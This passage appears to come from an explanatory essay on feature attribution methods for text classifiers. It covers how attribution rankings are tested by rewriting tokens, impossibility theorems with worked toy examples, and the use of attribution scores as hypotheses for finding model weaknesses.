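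The editor first rewrites the top 10 percent of tokens. If the classifier's label doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. If the attribution method ranks the words the classifier depends on highest, fewer changes should be needed to change the label.

On film reviews, using the version of Gemma-2b trained on labelled reviews, an average of 44 to 46 percent of the tokens had to be changed when they were ranked by integrated gradients, depending on the editor. The figures were the same for random rankings, but only 32 to 36 percent for rankings by the length of the gradient. Since the search stops at 50 percent, an average of 45 means that at least half the texts reached that limit.

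Integrated gradients did poorly here, but the test used a weak version of the method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20. Changing the baseline made a large difference for BERT in tests by Enguehard and by Bastings and colleagues, and it might do so here. Still, the result shows that a common setup can produce a ranking no better than chance.

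### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better settings can't remove every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that methods with certain properties can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. The theorem has two conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do.
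- The class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

A classifier with one input x shows why completeness causes trouble. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two functions:

- F(x) = x
- G(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both rise from 0 to 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 for x in each. But if x increases from 1 to 1.1, F rises to 1.1 and G falls to 0.88. In a film review, stronger praise beyond this point would make F's output more positive and G's less positive, perhaps because extravagant praise is often sarcastic. Someone who sees only the score has to make the same prediction for both functions, so they will be wrong about one. The same ambiguity can occur in a network with many other inputs because, by linearity, adding the same function of those inputs to F and to G adds the same scores to both.

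The theorem's conditions exclude linear models and the plain gradient. In a linear model, dividing a score by the distance from the baseline gives the coefficient, which predicts the effect of any further change. The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, and by definition it gives the right answer for extremely small changes (1 for F and −1 for G at x = 1). Replacing a word is a larger change, so the gradient exception is of limited use for text.

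The theorem establishes that a complete and linear method *can* fail, not that it fails on most trained classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the problem also appears in neural networks on real data. They suggest choosing a precise question about the model, then running the model on many changed inputs to answer it. For F and G, one extra run at x = 1.1 would answer the question.

Other impossibility results start from simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores for each feature can't represent some very simple functions when a group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring groups instead. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from the others. "Beautiful"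 and "lovely" would be nearly collinear if they almost always occurred together. The researchers checked their proofs by computer, which guards against errors in reasoning but not against definitions that fit text badly.

Some uses of attributions require instability. One is recourse, which means showing people how they could change a decision made about them. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, in general, no attribution method can always give useful guidance for recourse and also stay stable under small changes to the input.

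For example, suppose a program accepts applicants whose value x is at most −1 or at least 1 and rejects everyone in between, and that applicants can change x by at most 1. An applicant at 0.1 can reach 1 but not −1, so useful advice is to increase x. For an applicant at −0.1, useful advice is to decrease it. The two applicants are almost identical and are both rejected, but helpful explanations for them must point in opposite directions.

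### The case for attributions as hypotheses

Attributions can be useful even if they don't prove that a model understands anything. A high score can be a reason to test a word, and a low score on an important word can be a reason to check whether the model ignored it. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients this way to find weaknesses, then wrote questions that exploited them.

Their results suggest that words with high scores do influence a model's answers. For the image network, they used words that often had high scores to write phrases that add nothing to a question. Placing "in not many words" before every question lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 32.5 percent. "Answer this for me", which is also four words long but contains words with low scores, lowered it only to 49.8 percent. They computed the scores with a padding baseline, which later researchers have criticised.

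The scores also helped to predict which misleading sentences would fool the network that reads passages. Another group had written these sentences to resemble an answer without being one. A sentence fooled the network 37 percent of the time when it left out a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question, and 60 percent of the time otherwise. This difference is far too small to predict reliably whether any single sentence will fool the network.

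Bastings and colleagues defend attributions on similar grounds. They cite studies in which BERT classifiers learned to ignore most of an IMDb review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer who saw those few tokens highlighted could remove the ratings from the training data. Bastings and colleagues accept that the scores don't reveal a model's logic, and that nobody could fully understand a prediction from them alone.

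If every hypothesis needs testing with edited texts, developers who already have a question, such as whether the name "Kim" affects the label, can start with the edits. Without a question, there are too many possible edits to try, and a list of words with surprising scores narrows the search. Integrated gradients often missed the planted cues, so whether the list works better than reading a few hundred of the model's mistakes probably depends on the model and the settings.

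A developer could easily test whether "charles" affects the label by changing the name in the original question to "robert" and putting "charles" into a question that begins with "how many". If the model still labels "did robert oakley play more minutes" as a yes/no question and "how many minutes did charles oakley play" as a question asking for a number, the name has little practical effect in these questions, however high its score. If the model labels either question differently, the developer has found a fault that stable scores would not have revealed.
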